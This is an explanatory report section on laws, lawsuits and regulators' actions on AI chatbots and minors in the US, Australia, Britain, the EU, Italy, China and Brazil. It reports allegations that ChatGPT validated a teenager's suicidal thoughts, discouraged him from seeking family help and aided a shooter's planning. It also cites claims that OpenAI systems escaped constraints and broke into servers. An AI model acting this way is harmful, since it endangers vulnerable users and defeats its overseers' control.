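Companies adopted most of the protections described so far voluntarily, but American law is starting to make some of them compulsory. It imposes three kinds of duty: to establish users' ages, to make the assistant treat minors differently, and to protect minors' data. The main federal law protects only the data of children under 13. Most of the other duties come from state laws, and California's are among the most detailed.

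### COPPA and "actual knowledge" of a child's age

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in 1998, requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies if the service is aimed at children or if the company has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. ChatGPT and Gemini are aimed at the general public, so whether COPPA applies to them usually depends on what the company knows. COPPA doesn't regulate what a chatbot tells a child, and it doesn't protect teenagers.

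The Act doesn't define actual knowledge. Under guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, a company has such knowledge if a child enters a birth date that shows she is under 13, or if a parent writes in to say so. A company with a general audience has no duty to investigate its users' ages.

It is harder to say whether an inferred age counts as knowledge. Suppose an 11-year-old registers with ChatGPT as a 19-year-old and asks for help with fractions. A flag from OpenAI's age-prediction model would indicate only that she is probably under 18, not that she is under 13. If a model instead estimated a 70% chance that she was under 13, the company could argue that a probability isn't knowledge. The FTC could reply that the company evidently believes the estimate if it uses it to change how ChatGPT answers her. If she writes "I'm 11" and a human reviewer reads it, the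 company can hardly deny knowing her age, but it is less clear whether the company knows if only the language model processes the sentence.

California's law on operating-system age signals treats a developer that receives one as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, according to *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, an explainer by the American law firm Kelley Drye. Although this is a state law, a company that had received an "under 13" signal would also struggle to claim ignorance under the federal COPPA.

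The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Personal information now includes biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints and face templates, and companies may not keep children's data indefinitely. They need separate consent to share a child's data with another company unless the service depends on sharing it, and the FTC said that training AI doesn't qualify for that exception.

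The rule creates a problem for age checks, because a selfie of a 12-year-old is itself a child's personal information. In February 2026 the FTC said it would not take action against general-audience services that collect such data only to determine age, even without a parent's consent, provided they protect it and delete it promptly.

### SB 243 and the definition of a companion chatbot

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates chatbot behaviour without requiring age checks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators, operators must have a protocol for users of all ages to prevent suicide and self-harm content and to refer those at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every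 three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

The law covers "companion chatbots", which may include general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. The term applies to any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. A system can meet this definition even if the company doesn't market it as a companion. The law exempts chatbots for customer service and internal productivity, characters in video games, and standalone voice-activated devices.

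According to the committee's analysis, ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots because they speak in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. When the governor signed the bill, CalMatters (2025), a California news site, also named ChatGPT as an example of what the bill covered. A committee analysis doesn't bind a court, and a company could argue that an assistant used for algebra isn't a companion. But the bill's wording makes that argument difficult for any assistant that remembers its users and chats with them about their day.

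### From a vetoed ban to Adam's Law

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions (California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025)). Few companies could have been confident of meeting that standard, because persistent users can sometimes get around a model's training. Newsom said the bill might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using such chatbots. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the two decisions as largely a victory for the technology groups that had lobbied on the bills.

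Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. Other child safety groups objected to its content and the process, and the two partners halted it. The legislature built on their framework in SB 1119, which passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026.

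The new law is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. OpenAI supported it. The law revives AB 1064's idea of listing harmful outputs, but operators only have to take "reasonable measures" to prevent them. A company that trains and tests its model carefully could therefore comply even if the model sometimes produces a listed output.

### What Adam's Law requires

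SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), so it probably covers the main general-purpose assistants too. It protects everyone under 18.

Adam's Law requires an operator to establish users' ages from the signal sent by the phone, computer or app store. If the signal doesn't work, the operator must use the method in California's law on social media feeds. An operator can instead give every user the protections for children. An operator that bars minors must also establish age and publish a description of how it does so. So if Claude counts as a companion chatbot, Adam's Law applies to it even though Anthropic doesn't admit minors.

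The rules on behaviour overlap heavily with OpenAI's principles for teenagers. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering the child excessively. The chatbot also must not discourage breaks or help a child hide their use of it. The ban on attempting to diagnose or treat a child's health problems may be the hardest to apply, because a child who asks whether her rash is an allergy wants something close to a diagnosis.

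The law's default settings, which only a parent can change, would require larger changes to ChatGPT:

| Setting | ChatGPT's current default for a linked teenager | Adam's Law from July 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory across chats | On, except in some regions | Off, with an exception for ages 16 and 17 if the operator adds safeguards |
| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours per day |
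| Use of chats to improve models | On | Allowed only if necessary for the service, for safety or security, or for legal reasons |

If the teenager has no linked parent account, nobody can change the defaults on memory and time. The time limit covers all use of the chatbot, including homework, so a 17-year-old revising for an exam would have to stop after two hours, even if her parents don't know the controls exist. This gives teenagers a new reason to want OpenAI to treat their accounts as adult accounts.

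Under California's law, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. News coverage has overstated this duty. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The operator may notify the parent only if that doesn't risk serious harm to the child, which would let a company avoid alerting an abusive father, and it must tell the child. Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the chatbot conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the records for at least three years.

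Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue for damages. Companies must have an outside auditor check their compliance by January 2029, though those with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

Adam's Law seems to leave a gap between the end of SB 243's duties towards known minors and the start of the new duties on behaviour. It deletes the old duties without a delayed start date, so the deletion should take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the new duties begin. From January to June, California would require a suicide protocol for everyone but no break reminders for minors.

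### Default privacy settings for teenagers

Newsom signed AB 2246 on the same day as Adam's Law. AB 2246 replaces California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers online services that children under 18 are likely to use, according to *Age Appropriate Design Code Act*, a summary by the law firm Orrick. That includes general-purpose assistants with many teenage users, whether or not they are companion chatbots.

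A covered company must either estimate users' ages with a certainty appropriate to the risks or apply the protections to everyone. Under the April draft, privacy settings must be high by default and companies must explain their privacy terms in language suited to children, according to an official analysis by the California Legislature (2026). The new law drops the old law's requirement for impact assessments, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

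AB 2246 mainly concerns data and the design of services. It would affect whether a 15-year-old's conversations are private by default, but the rules on what the assistant tells her come from Adam's Law.

### Other states and Congress

New York has had a law on AI companions since November 2025. Like California's SB 243, it requires a protocol for responding to suicide risk and reminders that the user is talking to AI. But it covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, a definition that fits ChatGPT less clearly than California's does. In 2026 New York's legislature passed another bill, S. 9051, which builds on California's vetoed AB 1064.

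State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by a technology policy think tank. Ambrose opposes age verification and blanket bans, and warns that a patchwork of state rules would be costly to follow and do little to protect children. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies have pushed for definitions that would exempt some of their key products.

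The GUARD Act would go furthest of the bills in Congress. As Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, it would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and bar minors from AI companions. The age checks would apply to general-purpose assistants, but the ban would cover an assistant only if it is "designed" to encourage simulated friendship or emotional interaction. *Examining California’s new tech-related laws*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, calls the bill effectively a ban on chatbot use by minors, which is accurate only if the definition of a companion covers ordinary assistants.

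Rival bills would mostly let minors keep using chatbots. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would set safety and privacy duties for providers of AI chatbots in general (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). A bill on companion chatbots from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or have romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that another proposal, the CHATBOT Act, would force a single model of parenting on every family (Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*).

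The House passed a package of child safety bills in June 2026. In August a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals, including measures on chatbots, after several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The two chambers would have to agree on one text before any of these measures became law.

| Law or bill | Duty to establish age | Duty on behaviour | Duty on data | Covers general-purpose assistants? |
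|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA (in force) | No | No | Yes, under 13 | Yes, if the company knows a user is under 13 |
| SB 243, California (in force) | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| Adam's Law, California (from 2027) | Yes, or protect everyone | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| AB 2246, California (from 2027) | Yes, or protect everyone | Design and privacy settings only | Yes | Yes, if children are likely to use them |
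| AI companion law, New York (in force) | No | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| GUARD Act (federal bill, as introduced) | Yes | Bars minors from companions | Limits on age-check data | Age checks yes; ban uncertain |

### From Garcia to Raine

While legislators debated new duties, families sued under existing product liability and negligence law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after developing what she described as a romantic relationship with one of the product's characters.

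In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case on free speech grounds and let the product liability claims proceed, without deciding whether the chatbot had caused the death. Character Technologies and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided that question. The case also concerned a companion app rather than a general-purpose assistant.

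The best-known case about a general-purpose assistant is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in California in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It argued in a court filing that he had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

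The quotations from the chat logs are evidence of what ChatGPT told Adam, but a court would have to decide whether those messages caused his death and whether OpenAI is legally responsible. Lecher writes that Adam died after "receiving tips from ChatGPT", and Padilla's office writes of "coaching". Both present these claims as fact, although the legislature's own committee still described them as allegations in July 2026.

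In November 2025 two legal groups filed more lawsuits against OpenAI. One concerned a 17-year-old in Georgia and another a 23-year-old in Texas, both of whom had died by suicide. If the allegations in the Texas case are true, even a perfect age check would have made no difference, because a 23-year-old gets the adult version.

Later cases also concern harm to others. After an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, court filings alleged that ChatGPT had validated her violent ideas and helped her plan. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier without telling the Canadian police, and she had opened another.

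The largest settlement so far is about social media. In August 2026, after a trial had begun, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to a coalition of states that accused it of knowingly harming teenagers' mental health, CalMatters reports. Meta must also stop sending minors notifications during school hours and limit "likes" on their accounts. The case was about features such as infinite scrolling, not Meta AI, and the settlement is not a finding of liability.

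### The FTC's inquiry and Florida's request

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, to explain how they test and limit their chatbots' effects on children. The FTC used its power to demand information for a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about parents' reports of chatbots that encouraged eating disorders, pursued romances with children and told a child how to hide that they had stopped taking prescribed medication. The attorneys general asked for independent audits and for conversations suited to the user's age, but the letter can't legally compel companies to provide either.

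On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI and Sam Altman from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails supervised by third parties (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The underlying suit accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence. Uthmeier says the company has admitted that it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

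Much of Florida's request for an emergency order against OpenAI concerns matters other than harm to minors. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the request cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints and broke into other organisations' servers. Those incidents may support closer supervision of OpenAI's research, but they don't show that ChatGPT harms a 15-year-old who uses it for chemistry. A temporary injunction would restrict OpenAI before a trial had tested any of these claims by the state. An order to keep minors out would also require OpenAI to establish the age of every user in Florida, including adults.

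### What the Supreme Court decided in Paxton

The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what legislators and courts can require. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors.

The outcome depended on how strictly the Court examined the law. Strict scrutiny, which most laws fail, requires a state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a law that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court had applied strict scrutiny in 2004 to a federal law meant to keep online pornography from minors, but in *Paxton* it chose intermediate scrutiny by six votes to three.

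The majority reasoned that minors have no constitutional right to material that is obscene for them, so a state may keep it from them and ask for proof of age to do so. Adults have a right to much of this material, but the majority saw showing an ID as an incidental burden on that right. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law burdened adults' speech because of its content and should have faced strict scrutiny.

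### Why an assistant's mixed content is a harder case

The reasoning in *Paxton* fits a law that requires proof of age before ChatGPT writes erotica, but it fits much less well if the law requires proof of age for any use of ChatGPT. Most of what people get from an assistant is material that minors may lawfully read, such as an explanation of photosynthesis. Minors have a right to that material, and so do adults who won't upload a passport. The Texas threshold of one third also makes little sense for an assistant, which writes each answer on request and has no fixed set of pages to count.

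Advice on dieting or suicide isn't obscene, so restricting it raises a different problem. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children. A law against an assistant's harmful but non-sexual answers could face the same objection.

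All of this assumes that a chatbot's answers are protected speech. California's committee staff doubt that they are, relying partly on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken when an AI system, rather than a person, makes the expressive choice. The judge in Garcia's case was also not prepared, at that early stage, to treat Character.AI's output as speech.

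The committee quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in support, but he also points out that restricting AI can violate people's rights. Even if ChatGPT has no rights, a ban on answers about contraception would restrict what a 16-year-old who asks can learn. Rules that stop an AI from claiming to be conscious or sending romantic messages are easier to defend because they take away little information.

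### Rulings since Paxton

Most of the relevant rulings so far concern social media, and they conflict:

| Court | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit, September 2025 | California's limits on addictive feeds for minors | Largely in effect; court blocked the default that hides like counts |
| District court, February 2026 | Virginia's one-hour default limit for under-16s | Blocked while the case continues |
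| Ninth Circuit, March 2026 | California's old design code | Age estimation unblocked; rules on data use and dark patterns still blocked |
| Sixth Circuit, June 2026 | Ohio's restrictions on minors' social media accounts | Upheld |
| District court, June 2026 | Nebraska's social media law | Age verification and parental consent blocked; parents' dashboard allowed |

Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt and oppose these laws, see the Ohio ruling as extending *Paxton* beyond pornography. The Nebraska decision, issued the same month, reached the opposite result. The judge thought that requiring age verification and parental consent would probably violate the rights of both users and companies, but allowed a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026)).

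The Virginia case matters most for Adam's Law, which also sets a default time limit that parents can change. The judge concluded that NetChoice, the group of technology companies challenging the Virginia law, was likely to win on First Amendment grounds (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). That ruling doesn't bind courts in California. A court might also see a difference between limiting a teenager's conversations with friends and limiting her time with a machine.

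California's courts will pay more attention to the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in the state. It unblocked the old design code's requirement that companies either estimate users' ages or protect everyone, a choice similar to the one in Adam's Law. But it kept the rules on data use and dark patterns (manipulative designs) blocked because they were too vague, according to Ungovr, a legal reference site. Adam's Law's ban on praise "disproportionate to the context" may also be too vague, since a company can't easily tell how much praise is proportionate for, say, a 14-year-old's first poem. If a court struck down that rule, a severability clause would keep the rest of the law in force.

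## Law in Australia, Britain, the European Union and elsewhere

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what a law on AI assistants can require. Elsewhere, it has often been unclear whether the law covers assistants, because legislators wrote most online safety rules for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. An assistant that converses privately with a user doesn't clearly fit any of those categories.

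### Australia's codes for AI chatbots

Australia has a binding code that covers generative AI directly. Industry associations draft such codes, and the regulator, eSafety, gives them legal force by registering them. The code that covers AI chatbots took effect on March 9, 2026, according to eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content*.

The code protects everyone under 18 in Australia. It applies to services that could generate pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm material, extreme violence, or instructions for violence. A company is exempt from the code's rules for high-impact generative AI if its safeguards make the risk of such output "immaterial". The regulator, eSafety, states in *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025) that the consequences are almost always significant, so the company has to show that such output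 is very unlikely. It adds that even general-purpose services that prohibit this material usually carry some risk that users will get around the safeguards.

eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) requires companies that aren't exempt to rate how likely Australian children are to generate each kind of material. If the risk is high, the company must check users' ages before they can generate the material. If the risk is moderate, it can either check ages or prevent the output for everyone. If it chooses prevention, it must keep testing its models and fixing the problems it finds. An assistant that wrote erotica for adults would probably need an age check for that feature, but the rules would still let a 14-year-old use it for algebra. It might not need a check for violent instructions if it refused to give them to anyone.

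eSafety accepts many kinds of age check, including identity documents, face estimates, credit cards, a parent's word and AI that infers age from data. It doesn't accept self-declaration alone or a clause in the terms of use. A company that offered only a document check would probably fail the fairness test, because some adults have no documents. There is no minimum accuracy. Each company sets its own acceptable error rates, but eSafety expects it to test them and be able to report them.

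OpenAI's age prediction is therefore an acceptable type of check, and Australia's regulator could ask for the error rates that OpenAI hasn't published. It may have to wait, because no company has to file its first compliance report until March 2027, a year after the code took effect.

The code's effect on ChatGPT is hard to isolate. iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens* reports that OpenAI planned full access in Australia for September 8, three weeks after the launch. The timing doesn't show that the code caused the delay, because the code had already applied for five months and doesn't require a teen version. The code did make part of what OpenAI does voluntarily a legal duty, at least for the five kinds of material, but it doesn't cover flattery or claims to have feelings.

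If a company breaks the code, eSafety can direct it to comply. If it ignores the direction, a court can impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety. Enforcement on AI has so far focused on companion apps. In October 2025 eSafety demanded information from four companies that run them, and some have since improved their age checks. In March 2026 AI companies were mostly complying with the new codes, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites*. eSafety has also announced the first court case under the related codes on illegal material, which is against the messaging service Telegram over terrorist videos and does not involve chatbots.

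### Australia's new duty of care

A new Australian law may soon replace the codes. On November 25, 2026, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm before it happens. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons wrote in *Digital duty of care* (2026) that the September draft of the law would replace the codes.

The government had proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million under the new law, but a deal with the Greens raised it to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). For a company with revenue of A$20 billion, that would be A$1 billion, about 20 times the A$49.5 million penalty for ignoring a direction under the codes. People harmed by a breach will also be able to take legal action against the company, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia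 Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026).

In October the House of Representatives passed an amendment on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage a child to depend on them in place of human relationships, a harm the codes don't cover. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) says the wording requires both elements. A chatbot that once tells a 15-year-old it missed her may simulate intimacy without encouraging her to depend on it. California's Adam's Law is stricter here, because it treats simulated romantic interest as a problem in itself. The Australian amendment doesn't ban children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

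The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the Act "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador objected that vaguely defined harms and heavy fines would push companies to censor lawful speech.

### Which chatbots Britain's Online Safety Act covers

Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, mainly with social media and search engines in mind. The regulator, Ofcom, explained how the Act applies to AI in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). According to *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), by the British law firm RPC, the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the internet, or can generate pornography. Many standalone chatbots do none of these.

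The law firm Katten notes in *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* that the Act covers AI-generated content as user content when users share it on a social platform. A forum therefore has duties regarding a teenager's post of a chatbot's advice on starvation diets, but the chatbot's maker may have none if she only reads that advice in a private chat.

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can search the web, so the Act probably covers them at least in part. It is less clear how the Act treats answers given without a search, and a conversation about a teenager's suicidal thoughts may not involve one.

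### What "highly effective" means to Ofcom

Services that allow pornography must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from it. Ofcom's guidance defines this by whether a method is accurate in tests, robust in real use, reliable and fair, rather than by a percentage. eSafety's guidance takes a similar approach.

Ofcom also lists methods that can meet the standard if a company implements them well, including matching a face to an identity document, estimating age from a face, and checks through a bank, credit card or mobile phone operator. Self-declaration can't meet it. The list doesn't mention inferring age from conversations, but it isn't exhaustive, and a company could try to show that its system is good enough. An assistant that offered erotica in Britain might therefore need a face or document check for every adult who wanted it. Australia's code, by contrast, names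 AI inference as an acceptable method.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In January 2026 it opened two investigations into AI services. One concerns age checks at Novi, a companion chatbot company with between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in Britain, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. The other concerns X, where people used the chatbot Grok to create and share sexual images of real people, including children. Neither investigation is about whether an assistant's answers are suitable for a 14-year-old.

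Ofcom (2026) also described the limits of its powers over chatbots when it set out its next steps on X. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, the government responded to the Grok scandal by announcing that it would seek powers to bring chatbots such as Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT clearly within the Act. That would remove the distinction between chatbots that search the web and those that don't, but the government or Ofcom would still have to decide what a chatbot may tell a minor.

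### European Union rules on data, platforms and AI

No single EU law governs how an assistant treats minors. Three laws each cover part of the subject.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the age at which children can consent to an online service using their data. The default is 16, but member states can lower it to as young as 13. Below that age a parent has to consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that the parent has done so. The rule applies only when the company relies on consent rather than another legal basis, such as needing the data to provide the service. The GDPR doesn't regulate what an assistant tells a child.

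The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors, and the European Commission published guidelines on how to do so in July 2025. They recommend strict age verification for pornography and gambling, with the EU's age-verification app as one option, and reject self-declaration of age. They also advise platforms against switching on AI chatbots automatically for minors or encouraging minors to use them. Fines for breaching the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue.

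Under this law, however, a platform is a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public. Instagram is one, so the guidelines are relevant to Meta AI inside Instagram. Conversations with ChatGPT are private, so the guidelines probably don't apply to them. ChatGPT's web search could bring it under the Act's separate rules for very large search engines, which have to assess and reduce risks to minors.

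The AI Act applies to assistants more directly. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A chatbot that played on a lonely 13-year-old's fear of abandonment to keep her talking all night might break this rule. But a regulator would have to show that the chatbot distorted her behaviour and significant harm was at least likely, which would be difficult if she also used it for homework. The Act doesn't require an age check, but it does require chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious.

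In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if a parent agrees. If this became law, its effect on ChatGPT would depend largely on whether ChatGPT counted as a companion. Several American bills present the same difficulty.

Panzer reported in January 2026 that OpenAI planned to bring age prediction to the EU some weeks after other regions "to account for regional requirements".

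### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted earlier than most regulators. Its case began with a technical fault in ChatGPT on March 20, 2023, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days later it restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data, partly because nothing stopped children from using the service, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. ChatGPT returned about a month later, after OpenAI had made its privacy policy more visible and let Europeans keep their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. OpenAI also agreed to ask Italian users their age, but relied only on self-declaration.

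In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public awareness campaign. The regulator's complaints included the lack of age verification, an inadequate legal basis for training on personal data and a failure to report the data breach, according to *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*.

The Court of Rome suspended the decision imposing the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The reason was jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with its main European base in one member state deals mainly with that country's regulator. OpenAI had established itself in Ireland before the Garante issued its decision, so the Irish authority had become the lead regulator. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court decided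 the case on this point alone and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The judgment therefore doesn't establish whether ChatGPT needed better age checks in 2023.

### Replika and the rule for under-14s

The Garante also acted against Replika, a companion app made by the American company Luka. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children. Luka said it excluded minors, but the app had no check to keep them out. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million and found its newer age check still inadequate. Luka had no base in another EU country, so it couldn't use the jurisdictional argument that worked for OpenAI, and the different outcomes had little to do with which product was safer for children.

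Italy's parliament has since passed Law 132 of 2025, which requires children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI. Those aged 14 to 17 can consent to the use of their data themselves if the company explains it in language they understand. The law covers AI in general, so it applies to assistants as well as companion apps. It doesn't specify how a company should check a user's age or confirm that the adult who consents is the child's parent.

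OpenAI describes a stricter check for Italy, where Persona may ask for a selfie as well as a document. This makes it harder for a 16-year-old to use a parent's passport, but it also collects more data from every adult who goes through the check.

Persona's check establishes whether someone is 18, but Italy's law on parental consent depends on whether a child is 14. If a 12-year-old in Milan gives her age as 15, she gets the teen version, and Persona has no reason to ask her for a selfie or a document, neither of which would have caught her lie.

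### China, Brazil and other countries

Since 2023, China's rules on generative AI have required companies to prevent minors from relying on it too much or becoming addicted. The rules apply to services offered to the public, so they cover general-purpose assistants. If a company refuses to correct a breach, regulators can order it to suspend its service.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI, meaning systems that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would require a mode for minors, a guardian's consent before a minor uses emotional companionship services, and tools for guardians to limit time and block characters. A company would have to identify likely minors, switch them to the minors' mode and let them appeal, which is much the same process OpenAI uses. The draft goes further on crises by requiring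 a person to take over the conversation if a user of any age clearly threatens suicide. The rules would probably not cover an assistant that only answered questions about chemistry.

Brazil's child protection law for digital services, in force since March 2026, covers any digital product that people under 18 are likely to use, which should include ChatGPT and Gemini. Companies can't rely on users to declare their own age to keep minors away from unsuitable content, and they must offer protective default settings and tools for parents. App stores and operating systems must supply age signals. Fines can reach 10% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation.

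Singapore has started with app stores, which since April 2026 have had to stop under-18s from downloading unsuitable apps. Koh notes that chatbots themselves have no such duty. Canada has proposed a law that would keep under-16s off social media and create a regulator to set safety standards for chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Canada wants to ban under-16s from social media*.

### Content bans, duties of care and minimum ages

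These laws mix three designs: banning certain output for minors, giving the company a general duty to prevent harm, and setting a minimum age.

| Rule | Main design | Age check | Covers ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's code | Content ban | Required if the risk is high; optional if moderate | Yes, unless the risk is immaterial |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act | Duty of care | Depends on the service | Yes |
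| Britain's Online Safety Act | Duty of care with content rules | "Highly effective" for pornography | Probably in part |
| EU Digital Services Act | Duty of care | Depends on the risk | Probably not private chats |
| EU AI Act | Ban on exploiting vulnerability | None | Yes |
| Italy's Law 132 | Parental consent under 14 | No method specified | Yes |
| China's draft on human-like AI | Duty of care with parental consent | Company must identify minors | If it interacts emotionally |
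| Brazil's child protection law | Duty of care with content rules | More than self-declaration for unsuitable content | Probably |

Suppose a 14-year-old tells an assistant that she has no friends, and it replies, "You don't need them. You have me." Australia's code doesn't prohibit this reply, because it isn't sexual or violent and doesn't promote self-harm. Under a duty of care, the company should have foreseen that its assistant might isolate a child, and Australia's amendment describes almost exactly this behaviour. Under a minimum age of 16, the company would have broken the law by admitting her, whatever the assistant said, though it would have a defence if she had got past a reasonable check.

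A content ban is the easiest of the three to test, because a regulator can enter a thousand prompts and count the forbidden answers. A company can comply without checking ages by blocking the material for everyone, including adults. The ban's weakness is that it covers only harms listed in advance.

A duty of care covers harms that the law doesn't list, but companies must guess what the regulator will consider reasonable. Mallesons warns that the Australian duty could have a chilling effect on free expression and that distinctions based on age are hard to apply. An assistant's maker could respond by refusing to discuss suicide with teenagers at all, which might seem legally safe but leave a teenager in danger without help.

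A minimum age is a simple rule, but it works only as well as the age check that enforces it. It also gives a company no reason to improve its answers for the children it excludes, some of whom will get past the check. Canada's bill tries to create that incentive for social media platforms by letting them apply for an exemption if they meet strong safety standards.

*Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, from the Parliament of Australia, reports that many participants in a Senate inquiry doubted that the codes, the minimum age for social media or age checks would be effective, and preferred a duty of care. The laws had barely started, so participants were giving opinions about their likely effects.

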